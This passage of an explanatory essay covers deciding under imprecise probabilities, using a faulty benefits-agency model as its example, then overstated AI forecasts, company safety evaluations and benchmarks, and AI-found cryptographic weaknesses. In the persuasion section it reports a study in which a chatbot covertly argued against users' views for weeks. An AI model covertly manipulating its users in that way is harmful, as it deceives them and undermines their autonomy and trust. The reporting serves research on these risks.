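Suspending judgement about S still limits what a forecaster can consistently say. If she accepts an audit showing that 12,000 valid claimants have already lost payments for over a month this year, she can't deny S or stay undecided about it, because the audit's result entails S. She also can't be undecided about whether more than 10,000 people will lose payments while denying that more than 5,000 will.

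Similar limits apply to ranges. If she is 95% sure of F, the claim that the deployed model has the fault, and accepts that P(S|F) is at least 0.2, she has to put P(S) at 0.19 or higher. She could no longer call S negligible, even if she had no idea how far above 0.19 the true figure was.

These limits leave plenty of room for doubt. The probabilities of the stages multiply, so she can believe that each stage is likely without believing S.

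### The objection from action

Many people find suspended judgement respectable in a seminar but useless to someone who has to make a decision. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agency must either repair the model or leave it alone, and postponing the decision leaves it alone for now.
2. To choose rationally, the agency must compare expected values, which weight each possible result by its probability.
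3. The expected value of leaving the model alone depends on a single probability for S.
4. Someone who has suspended judgement about S has no such number.

It seems to follow that an undecided person either relies on a number she hasn't admitted to or has no rational way to choose.

The first premise is correct, so having no view does not justify doing nothing. The fourth is true of a forecaster who has only a range. The second and third are weaker, as a worked example shows.

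### One decision at two prices

Suppose S would cause a loss of 100 units, and its probability is between 0.01 and 0.30 if the agency does nothing. The expected loss from doing nothing is then between 1 and 30 units. Suppose also that repairing the model would eliminate the risk.

If the repair costs 0.8 units, the agency should buy it, because the repair is worth its price whenever P(S) is above 0.008, and every value in the range is higher than that. The agency can therefore compare the two options without choosing a single value for P(S), so the third premise is false in this case.

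This result assumes that the repair removes all of the risk. If lost letters still gave S a probability of 0.005 after the repair, the repair would save only 0.5 units at the bottom of the range, and the agency could no longer be sure that it was worth 0.8.

A repair that costs 5 units is worth buying only if P(S) is above 0.05. The range includes values above and below that, so the committee is split and the agency needs another rule. One option is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best available choice. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

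| Choice | Regret if P(S) is 0.01 | Regret if P(S) is 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the repair for 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 25 |

Under this rule, the agency chooses the repair, because it will have overspent by only 4 units if the risk turns out to be tiny, whereas doing nothing could cost it 25 units more than necessary.

A more cautious rule is to compare options by their worst expected results within the range. Under this rule, any repair that costs less than 30 units is better than doing nothing, which could have an expected cost of 30. The rules lead to the same choice for very cheap and very expensive repairs, but to different choices for some in between.

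| Price of the repair | Is it better at every value in the range? | Minimax regret | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | Buy | Buy |
| 5 | Depends on the value | Buy | Buy |
| 20 | Depends on the value | Don't buy | Buy |
| 35 | No, it is worse at every value | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The agency therefore has to decide how cautious to be, which is partly a question about values. A forecaster can estimate the range of possible consequences, but she has no special authority to decide how cautious the agency should be.

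Another awkward feature of minimax regret is that adding an option the agency rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose the repair costs 12 units. Buying it has a largest regret of 11 and doing nothing has one of 18, so the agency buys it. Then a manager suggests expanding the use of the faulty model, which would save 10 units but double the probability of S. At the bottom of the range, the net gain from expanding would be 8 units, so the largest regret from buying the repair rises to 20, while the figure for doing nothing stays at 18. Under the rule, the agency now does nothing. Anyone using the rule should therefore first remove proposals that nobody would seriously consider.

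### Elga's two bets

The critic can't infer a hidden probability from the agency's decision to buy the repair for 5 units, because anyone who puts P(S) above 0.05 could make the same choice. But if the agency applied minimax regret at every price, it would buy below 15.5 units and refuse above that. Someone who gave S a probability of 0.155, the midpoint of the range, would do the same. The critic can then ask what the agency gained by using a range instead of a single probability.

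Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this problem in arguing that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He imagines someone who cares only about money and puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 10% and 80%. She knows that she will get two offers in quick succession and that her opinion about the rain won't change between them.

- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
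- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Someone with a precise probability would always accept at least one, because bet A is attractive when the probability of rain is below 60% and bet B is attractive when it is above 40%. But over the range from 10% to 80%, each bet is attractive at some probabilities and unattractive at others. If that makes each bet optional, it seems she may refuse both and give up the $5.

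A defender of probability ranges could adopt a strict rule, such as always betting according to the midpoint. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of using a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could require her to value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45.

Elga also considers more flexible rules. Under one, refusing bet A would narrow the bettor's range, so that she then accepts bet B. But she has learned nothing about the weather, so this would be like becoming confident of rain because she had put on a raincoat. Under another, she would plan to accept bet B. A third would treat the two refusals as irrational together, though each is acceptable alone. Elga objects that someone who has just refused bet A and someone who was only ever offered bet B face the same payoffs from bet B. If both care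 only about money, rationality can't require different things of them.

### Replies to Elga

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that someone can rationally refuse both bets. He thinks people have no duty to use the same probability in two separate decisions. His view is consistent, but it's hard to believe that refusing both is rational for someone who wants only money and can see in advance that taking both guarantees $5.

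Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the best worst case against Elga's objection. The rule does badly if someone offered bet A and then bet B considers them one at a time. The worst expected result is a loss of $5 for bet A and $7.50 for bet B, so she refuses both. But she knows that bet B is coming. If she has accepted bet A, adding bet B replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5, so she will take it. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B too and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both, without choosing a single probability for rain.

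Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise opinions are a kind of vagueness. On this view, a range is vague in the same way as the word "tall", which has clear and borderline cases but no exact cut-off.

Looking ahead seems to be the most useful reply for the benefits agency, because organisations often fail to do it. One department might turn down insurance that pays out if S happens, while another turns down a contract that pays if S doesn't, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit. An agency that uses ranges should review related decisions together.

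Elga's conclusion is also limited to perfect rationality, and he allows that rules for ranges might still guide imperfect people's decisions. He doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence should choose the same number. If one perfectly rational forecaster could give S a probability of 0.02 and another 0.25, an agency that consulted both would still have a range.

The strict rules are also easier to defend when an organisation uses them. An agency may need a fixed maximum price to treat similar cases alike, just as a school needs a closing date for applications. The price of 15.5 units can be a reasonable policy even if it isn't evidence of how likely S is.

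### Learning more and hedging

The agency may also be able to pay for more information. The *value of information* is how much it would save, on average, by improving decisions, before subtracting the cost of getting it. At a repair price of 0.8 units, a better estimate of P(S) within the range is worth nothing, because the agency would buy the repair whatever it learned.

If the repair costs 5 units, information could change the decision. Suppose an audit of appeal records would show that P(S) is either 0.01 or 0.30. If it is 0.01, the agency can skip the repair and save 4 units. If it is 0.30, the audit saves nothing, because the agency would have bought the repair anyway. The audit is therefore worth 2 units if the two answers are equally likely. It is never worth more than about 3.4 units, because when the low answer is very likely, the agency would skip the repair even without an audit.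 The agency can therefore refuse to pay 4 units for the audit without judging which answer is more likely.

Waiting also harms claimants, because the wrong rejections continue during the audit unless the agency turns the model off.

*Robust decision making* is a method for choosing plans that work tolerably well under many different assumptions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND describe it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it.

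At the benefits offices, they might add a third option in which caseworkers check every rejection. Suppose this costs 2 units and removes 80% of the risk.

| Choice | Expected cost if P(S) is 0.01 | Expected cost if P(S) is 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Check rejections by hand | 2.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Buy the repair for 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Checking by hand has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the cheapest option at either end of the range. The analysts would then look for ways it could fail. In a busy week, caseworkers caught about 40% of planted errors. If the checks removed only 40% of the risk, the expected cost at the top of the range would be 20 units instead of 8, and buying the repair would be the safer choice.

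The agency could also start with manual checks and agree to buy the repair if the average wait for an appeal exceeds 30 days in at least ten offices. That would let it act now and still respond to what it learns. It would have to choose the trigger carefully, because by the time waits reached 30 days, many people might already have lost a month's payments.

### Effects too distant to estimate

All of these calculations assume that the range covers everything that matters. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) examines decisions whose unforeseen effects could be much larger than the foreseeable ones. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when they conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. That child's life, and its effects on later generations, could matter far more than the help.

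Greaves thinks uncertainty about long-term effects is harmless when we are deciding whether to help a woman or walk past her. Helping her might lead to a dictator in the next century, but walking past might do so in exactly parallel ways. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects almost certainly won't be equal.

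"Complex cluelessness" is more serious. It arises when there are some reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects will be better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is charities that give out bednets to prevent malaria. The direct benefits of bednets are well documented, but saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror one another, so they don't simply cancel.

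Repairing the document checker could raise the same problem. A more accurate model might persuade the offices to stop training people to read payslips, which would leave them helpless in a later crisis. The repair might also teach the agency to find faults, and so prevent worse ones. Suppose these distant effects could be worth anything from −40 to +40 units. Without them, buying the repair for 0.8 units had an expected benefit of between 0.2 and 29.2. Including them widens the range to between −39.8 and 69.2, so the repair, which was the clearest recommendation in the example, is no longer clearly worth buying.

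Greaves compares three rules for choosing when a range gives no single answer. A permissive rule allows any option that no other option beats at every value. A restrictive rule forbids any option that some other option beats at even one value, which can rule out everything. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate in such cases whether an option is permissible. Greaves finds this third rule the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable, but the rule doesn't tell the agency what to do.

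*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Others deny that it is rational to use ranges of probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post about Elga's paper of the same name, agrees with Elga and therefore does not treat as a concern an argument that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to another. But if nobody can say why one precise probability for the distant effects is better than nearby ones, using it only hides the problem.

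Greaves also observes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without despair. This suggests that the agency can reasonably base its decision on the effects it can estimate, as long as it says which ones it has left out. It can also prefer options that are easy to reverse, such as keeping a few people trained to read payslips.

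### When precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that could cause harm even when the harm can't be estimated, are paralysing because they forbid every option, including precaution itself. For example, a government that delays new medicines until it is sure they are safe protects some patients from dangerous drugs but leaves others untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

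The benefits agency could easily make this mistake. If it switches the model off to prevent wrong rejections, caseworkers will have to read every document themselves, and the backlog might cause more than 10,000 people to lose payments. A rule against anything that might cause S would forbid both leaving the model on and switching it off.

The objection doesn't defeat rules that compare the risks on both sides. Suppose the probability of S is between 0.01 and 0.30 with the model on and between 0.02 and 0.20 with it off, and the two vary independently. If S does 100 units of harm, the largest regret is 28 for leaving the model on (30 − 2) and 19 for turning it off (20 − 1). Minimax regret therefore favours turning the model off, and the calculation includes the harm that turning it off could do.

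The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by adding a consistency test, under which no version of the principle can justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Sunstein himself supports special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

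### When suspension becomes evasion

A manager who says every month that it is too early to judge S may be right, or she may be avoiding an unwelcome answer. Her colleagues can ask her what evidence would let her decide, and when she expects to have it. She might answer that she'll expect S if payment records show more than 4,000 month-long losses in the first four months, and reject it if they show fewer than 500. If she can't name any such evidence, her indecision probably has little to do with the evidence.

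The test fits Friedman's (2017) argument in *Why Suspend Judging?* that someone who suspends judgement about a question still has it on her research agenda and is at least slightly sensitive to information that bears on it. By that standard, a manager whom no evidence could move hasn't suspended judgement.

The philosopher Matt McGrath disagrees with Friedman about this connection. He argues that a person might suspend judgement and stop inquiring, perhaps because her evidence is too messy and better evidence will arrive next year. Friedman replies that suspension is like curiosity, which people can feel about a question without investigating it. In *Being neutral*, McGrath distinguishes agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement, and counts only agnosticism as an attitude of the same general kind as belief.

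Either way, some honest people will fail a strict version of the test. If a manager is asked what would settle how the repair will affect politics in a hundred years, she could reasonably say that nothing available to her would. But then she can't use her uncertainty as a reason to wait, since waiting won't reduce it.

Very wide ranges can also be a form of evasion. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if S will happen as if it won't. It would move a range of 0.01 to 0.30 up to about 0.09 to 0.81. The new range is wider, but the decision is easier, because every value is now above 0.05 and the agency should buy the repair for 5 units. A forecaster whose range includes every probability between 0 and 1 would keep the same range however strong the evidence was. Joyce accepts that people in such complete ignorance can't learn, because learning requires some prior idea of what the evidence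 would mean.

Scoring can't fully solve this problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they really think. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities, but *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a mathematical result to argue that no such rule exists for imprecise ones. An agency could ask forecasters for a best guess along with their range and score only the guess, but a forecaster who has no best guess would have to invent one.

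People's actions can also show whether they believe the range they state. A manager who gives S a probability of 0.01 to 0.30 but refuses the repair at 0.8 units is acting as if the probability were below 0.008. She may have another reason, such as doubts about whether the repair will work, and she should say so. Otherwise, her real estimate of the risk is lower than the one she reports.

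## Cases where local and society-wide claims were confused

Researchers, officials and companies have often drawn conclusions about society from well-supported local findings without evidence for the steps in between. Some predicted widespread harm from a real AI ability or weakness. Others concluded that a system, or a whole economy, was safe because the part they had measured looked manageable.

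### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

By late 2023, people could cheaply make a convincing fake recording of a politician. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, says the calls reached up to 20,000 voters.

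Several prominent people expected fakes like this to disrupt elections. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2023) that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. The Information reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chair of Google, predicted the 2024 elections would be "a mess". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote.

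An easily made fake can't change an election unless someone distributes it, voters notice and believe it, and enough of them act differently in a close race. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the main bottleneck is attention, because a fake has to compete with everything else that people could be watching or reading. Persuading the voters who do see it is also hard. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in US general elections.

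The number of people affected can shrink quickly at each stage. If 10% of the 20,000 New Hampshire voters believed the call and half of them stayed home, Biden lost 1,000 votes in a primary that he won by tens of thousands.

Later studies found little sign of the predicted disruption. Researchers at the UK's Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. They saw no clear sign that results had shifted significantly from what polls predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined known uses of AI in 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. In the other 39, someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars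 at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote that essay, had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly checking their own forecast. The evidence also has gaps. Polls often miss by two or three points, so comparing them with results would not reveal a fake that moved half a percent of voters. A list of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody caught. And a quiet 2024 is weak evidence about elections with better tools and more users. By April 2026, The American Prospect (2026) described American politics as inundated with deepfakes.

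One forecaster did separate the local claim from the society-wide one. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would definitely affect the election but that nobody knew how much. His forecast was more careful than predicting a huge effect, but it would be hard to prove wrong, because almost any effect would count.

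### Persuasive chatbots

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that deepfakes can swing elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The AI wrote much longer replies, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

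Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that their results "imply that we are entering a world" with an excess of skilled advocacy, which could give more influence to people who are already powerful. They also listed reasons this might not happen, including that it is hard to get people to sit through a long political conversation without paying them. News coverage of earlier experiments made a similar leap with fewer reservations. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* suggested that chatbots could replace door-knocking and phone banks.

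Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested some of the missing stages. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for ordinary tasks for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group used only the unmodified chatbot.

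| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (plausible range 16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers tried to steer everyone towards economic topics partway through the study.

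Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received the covert argument because of the experiment, which is twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention is probably also weaker than a sustained argument.

Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those who received the argument was 0.14, though this comparison can't establish the cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 21 points may therefore overstate the effect remaining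 by election day.

The experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion will always fail. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, and changed only those instructions rather than training a model to persuade. But they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and paid people to keep using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues note that small effects could matter in a close election. A company that pushed harder would still risk losing customers, since even this chatbot's users were more likely to see it as biased and less willing to keep using it.

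Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that success in persuasion studies does not translate to the real world. His argument relies on a lack of evidence, but a successful covert campaign might leave little. Cost comparisons suggest a middle position. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On those figures, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it. This is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than "superhuman persuasion"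 suggests.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on text written by an earlier version of itself, then repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a rambling list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

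Ross Anderson, one of the paper's co-authors, had already drawn a much broader conclusion in a 2023 blog post, *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?* He compared AI text on the internet to plastic in the oceans, and predicted that this text would make it harder to train newer models on material from the web.

The experiment left out how developers would respond. Few would throw away their human-written text and train only on the latest AI output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* rounds is its original size multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*², a sum that never exceeds π²/6,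 or about 1.64.

| Rounds of training | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with language models showed a similar contrast. But the reply has limits too. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

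AI models have become far more capable since 2024, although the web now contains much more AI-written text. Some developers deliberately train on AI-generated text, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. This progress is strong evidence against a general decline in AI, but not against Anderson's narrower claim that web text would become less useful. Developers filter their data, buy some of it and use other training methods, so models could improve even as web text becomes less useful.

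### Safety conclusions in company test reports

AI companies also draw conclusions about risk from tests, and critics worry that these conclusions are too reassuring. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model was below the company's "High" risk level for biology, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so, and o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four main biology tests. OpenAI did not explain what score would have changed its conclusion.

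Three months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. This suggests that there was little room for error in the April conclusion, though it doesn't prove that conclusion wrong, because the agent was a newer system.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show the least a model can do but never the most. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in its original test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

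The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then changed it to about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. In Anthropic's tests on another set of research tasks, an older Claude model scored 0.21, although the evaluation organisation METR had got 0.51 from it. Anthropic replied that the scores were not directly comparable. That may be right, but readers still need to know which figure is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

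Even an accurate score for a model doesn't measure how people perform when they use it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for companies to measure "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as web search. They find that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have problems such as small samples and missing control groups. Their preferred measure divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it.

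Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons and experts scored them. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which are about 1.7 and 2.5 times the internet-only average. Anthropic considered a ratio of 5 or more a sign of significant additional risk, but with a baseline of 25%, even perfect scores would give a ratio of only 4.

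A ratio of scores can also understate the change in danger. Suppose a plan has five steps, the score is the chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the plan. Raising the score from 25% to 63% would then raise the chance of a sound plan from about 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. However, turning a sound plan into a working weapon would still take several more stages.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out the dangerous ability, so it did not treat the 2.5 result as proof of safety. It released Sonnet 4 without those protections. A company can reasonably base its conclusion on many tests and expert opinions together, with no single decisive score. But outsiders can check such a judgement only if the company explains which results mattered most and what would have changed the conclusion.

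### Benchmark scores as real-world outcomes

The same problem affects safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They also found that some, including 2023 benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues and by Hall and colleagues, presented such rates as "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour. A pass rate describes how a model responded to a chosen set of prompts. The probability of harm also depends on how often real users make similar requests and what they do with the answers.

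Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions about fraud and weapons. Model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the fraud questions and none of the weapons questions, and model B does the reverse. Both fail 5% of the test. If real users make 1,000 requests about fraud and 100 about weapons, model A gives 100 harmful answers and model B gives 10.

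Those ten answers could still do more damage than the hundred. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most benchmarks also test only a single question and answer, so they would miss harmful advice that a user gets gradually over a long conversation.

Yu and colleagues use AIR 2024 as a detailed example. It tests whether models refuse requests that government regulations or company policies prohibit. They praise its broad coverage, but object that it reports a refusal rate of 89% as if it were exact. They also say it doesn't discuss how its results translate into risk when people use the model.

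Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use. This makes sense only after adjusting the rate for how common harmful requests are, as they recommend elsewhere in the review. A model that fails on 5% of deliberately harmful prompts would fail in far fewer than 5% of ordinary conversations, because most users never ask for anything harmful.

Checking scores against later harm would help most. Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that do anything similar, though one, MEDFAIR, links its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. Without such checks, a company that halves its model's toxicity score doesn't know how much it has reduced harm to users, if at all.

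### Subprime mortgages in 2007

Financial officials made a similar mistake before the global financial crisis. In 2007, about 14% of US home loans were subprime, made to borrowers with weak credit. Around 11% of subprime loans with adjustable interest rates were in foreclosure or at least 90 days overdue. That March, Ben Bernanke, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effect on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained".

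In 2007, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke knew about the bad subprime loans but underestimated how their effects would spread. Banks had packaged the loans into securities, which many financial firms financed with short-term borrowing. When lenders could no longer tell who would bear the losses, they pulled back from sound firms as well as weak ones. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and US unemployment reached 10% a year later. Bernanke told the official inquiry in 2010 that subprime losses alone were too small to explain the crisis. So even an accurate estimate of those losses in 2007 would have made the danger look small.

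### Reasonable forecasts and warnings that prevent harm

A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted event never happens. Suppose one forecaster gave AI a 30% chance of disrupting an election and another gave it 5%. After one election without disruption, an observer who initially trusted them equally should give the second only a 58% chance of being right. After ten such elections, that would rise to about 95% if the elections were independent. But elections share the same AI tools and social media platforms, so the evidence is weaker. Most of the public warnings about 2024 can't be judged even this way, because they included no probabilities.

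Warnings can also prevent what they predict. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes and can change how people act. Warnings about deepfakes led to action. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 US states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of which passed them in 2024. US regulators also fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million, which may have discouraged imitators.

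It is much harder to show that these measures worked. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn't Deepfakes* (2024) noted that many of the new rules came only weeks before the election and would probably have little effect. Researchers could compare states with and without such laws. If deepfakes did equally little harm in both groups, the laws were probably not the reason, although warnings in the national news could have made voters everywhere more sceptical.

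Warnings can also do harm, through the same kind of social amplification that led buyers to avoid uncontaminated goods from Goiânia. After months of warnings about AI fakes, a false claim spread that real photographs of crowds at a Kamala Harris event were fabricated (Atlantic Council, 2024). A politician caught in a real recording can use the same doubt to deny it.

Forecasters can make their warnings easier to judge by stating how they assume others will respond. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that an election is disrupted if platforms do nothing and a 10% chance if they remove fakes within an hour. If the platforms did remove them that quickly and the election was quiet, that wouldn't show the 40% estimate was wrong.

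### What each group got wrong

The people who expected disrupted elections, mass persuasion or a decline in AI had strong evidence about the first stage and assumed the later stages would follow almost automatically. Better evidence about the first stage would not have corrected this assumption. A more realistic deepfake, for example, would have made the forecasts sound more convincing without showing that anyone would watch it.

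The reassuring conclusions depended on the assumption that a measurement of one part set a limit on the total harm. But a model with better tools may be able to do more than its test score shows, and the panic caused by losses on bad loans may do more harm than the losses themselves.

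## Reporting a fault without misstating its reach

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The fault lay in the cryptography, not in the AI models. In the first week of December, officials and companies had to warn people about the weaknesses without helping anyone exploit them. They disclosed very little, so rumours spread.

Banks, websites and messaging apps rely on cryptography based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The most common methods are RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. No such computer exists yet, but the discoveries gave people a second reason to switch.

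### Four statements in four days

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces the notice. The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

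Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, answered journalists' questions on December 3. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

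| | Mathematical weakness | Practical use | Exposure | Public harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA notice | Affects some systems now in use | No working attack mentioned, but adversaries are storing data to decrypt later | Nearly all modern technology depends on cryptography, and some devices are hard to update | "Significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information; no estimate of harm to people |
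| Three US agencies | Affects some cryptography now in use | No details | No details | No "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography |
| NCSC | New, valid and in algorithms now in use | Criminals unlikely to be able to exploit it | About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection | No immediate threat; the public generally shouldn't worry about bank accounts |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | In the underlying mathematics, where it has always existed | Methods withheld | Post-quantum standards unaffected | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

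None of the four statements named an algorithm or gave the computing power an attack would need, so the public learned that a local failure existed but not which system had it or how bad it was.

The missing number matters because cryptographers use the word "broken" broadly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers define the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if any attack is faster than its designers thought possible, even if nobody could carry out the attack.

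A cryptographer could call P-256 broken whether a new attack needed 2¹¹⁰ steps or 2⁷⁰. The best publicly known attack takes roughly 2¹²⁸. The 2¹¹⁰-step attack would be about 260,000 times faster than that, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need 41 million years to finish it. The same machine would finish the 2⁷⁰-step attack in about 20 minutes.

### "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread"

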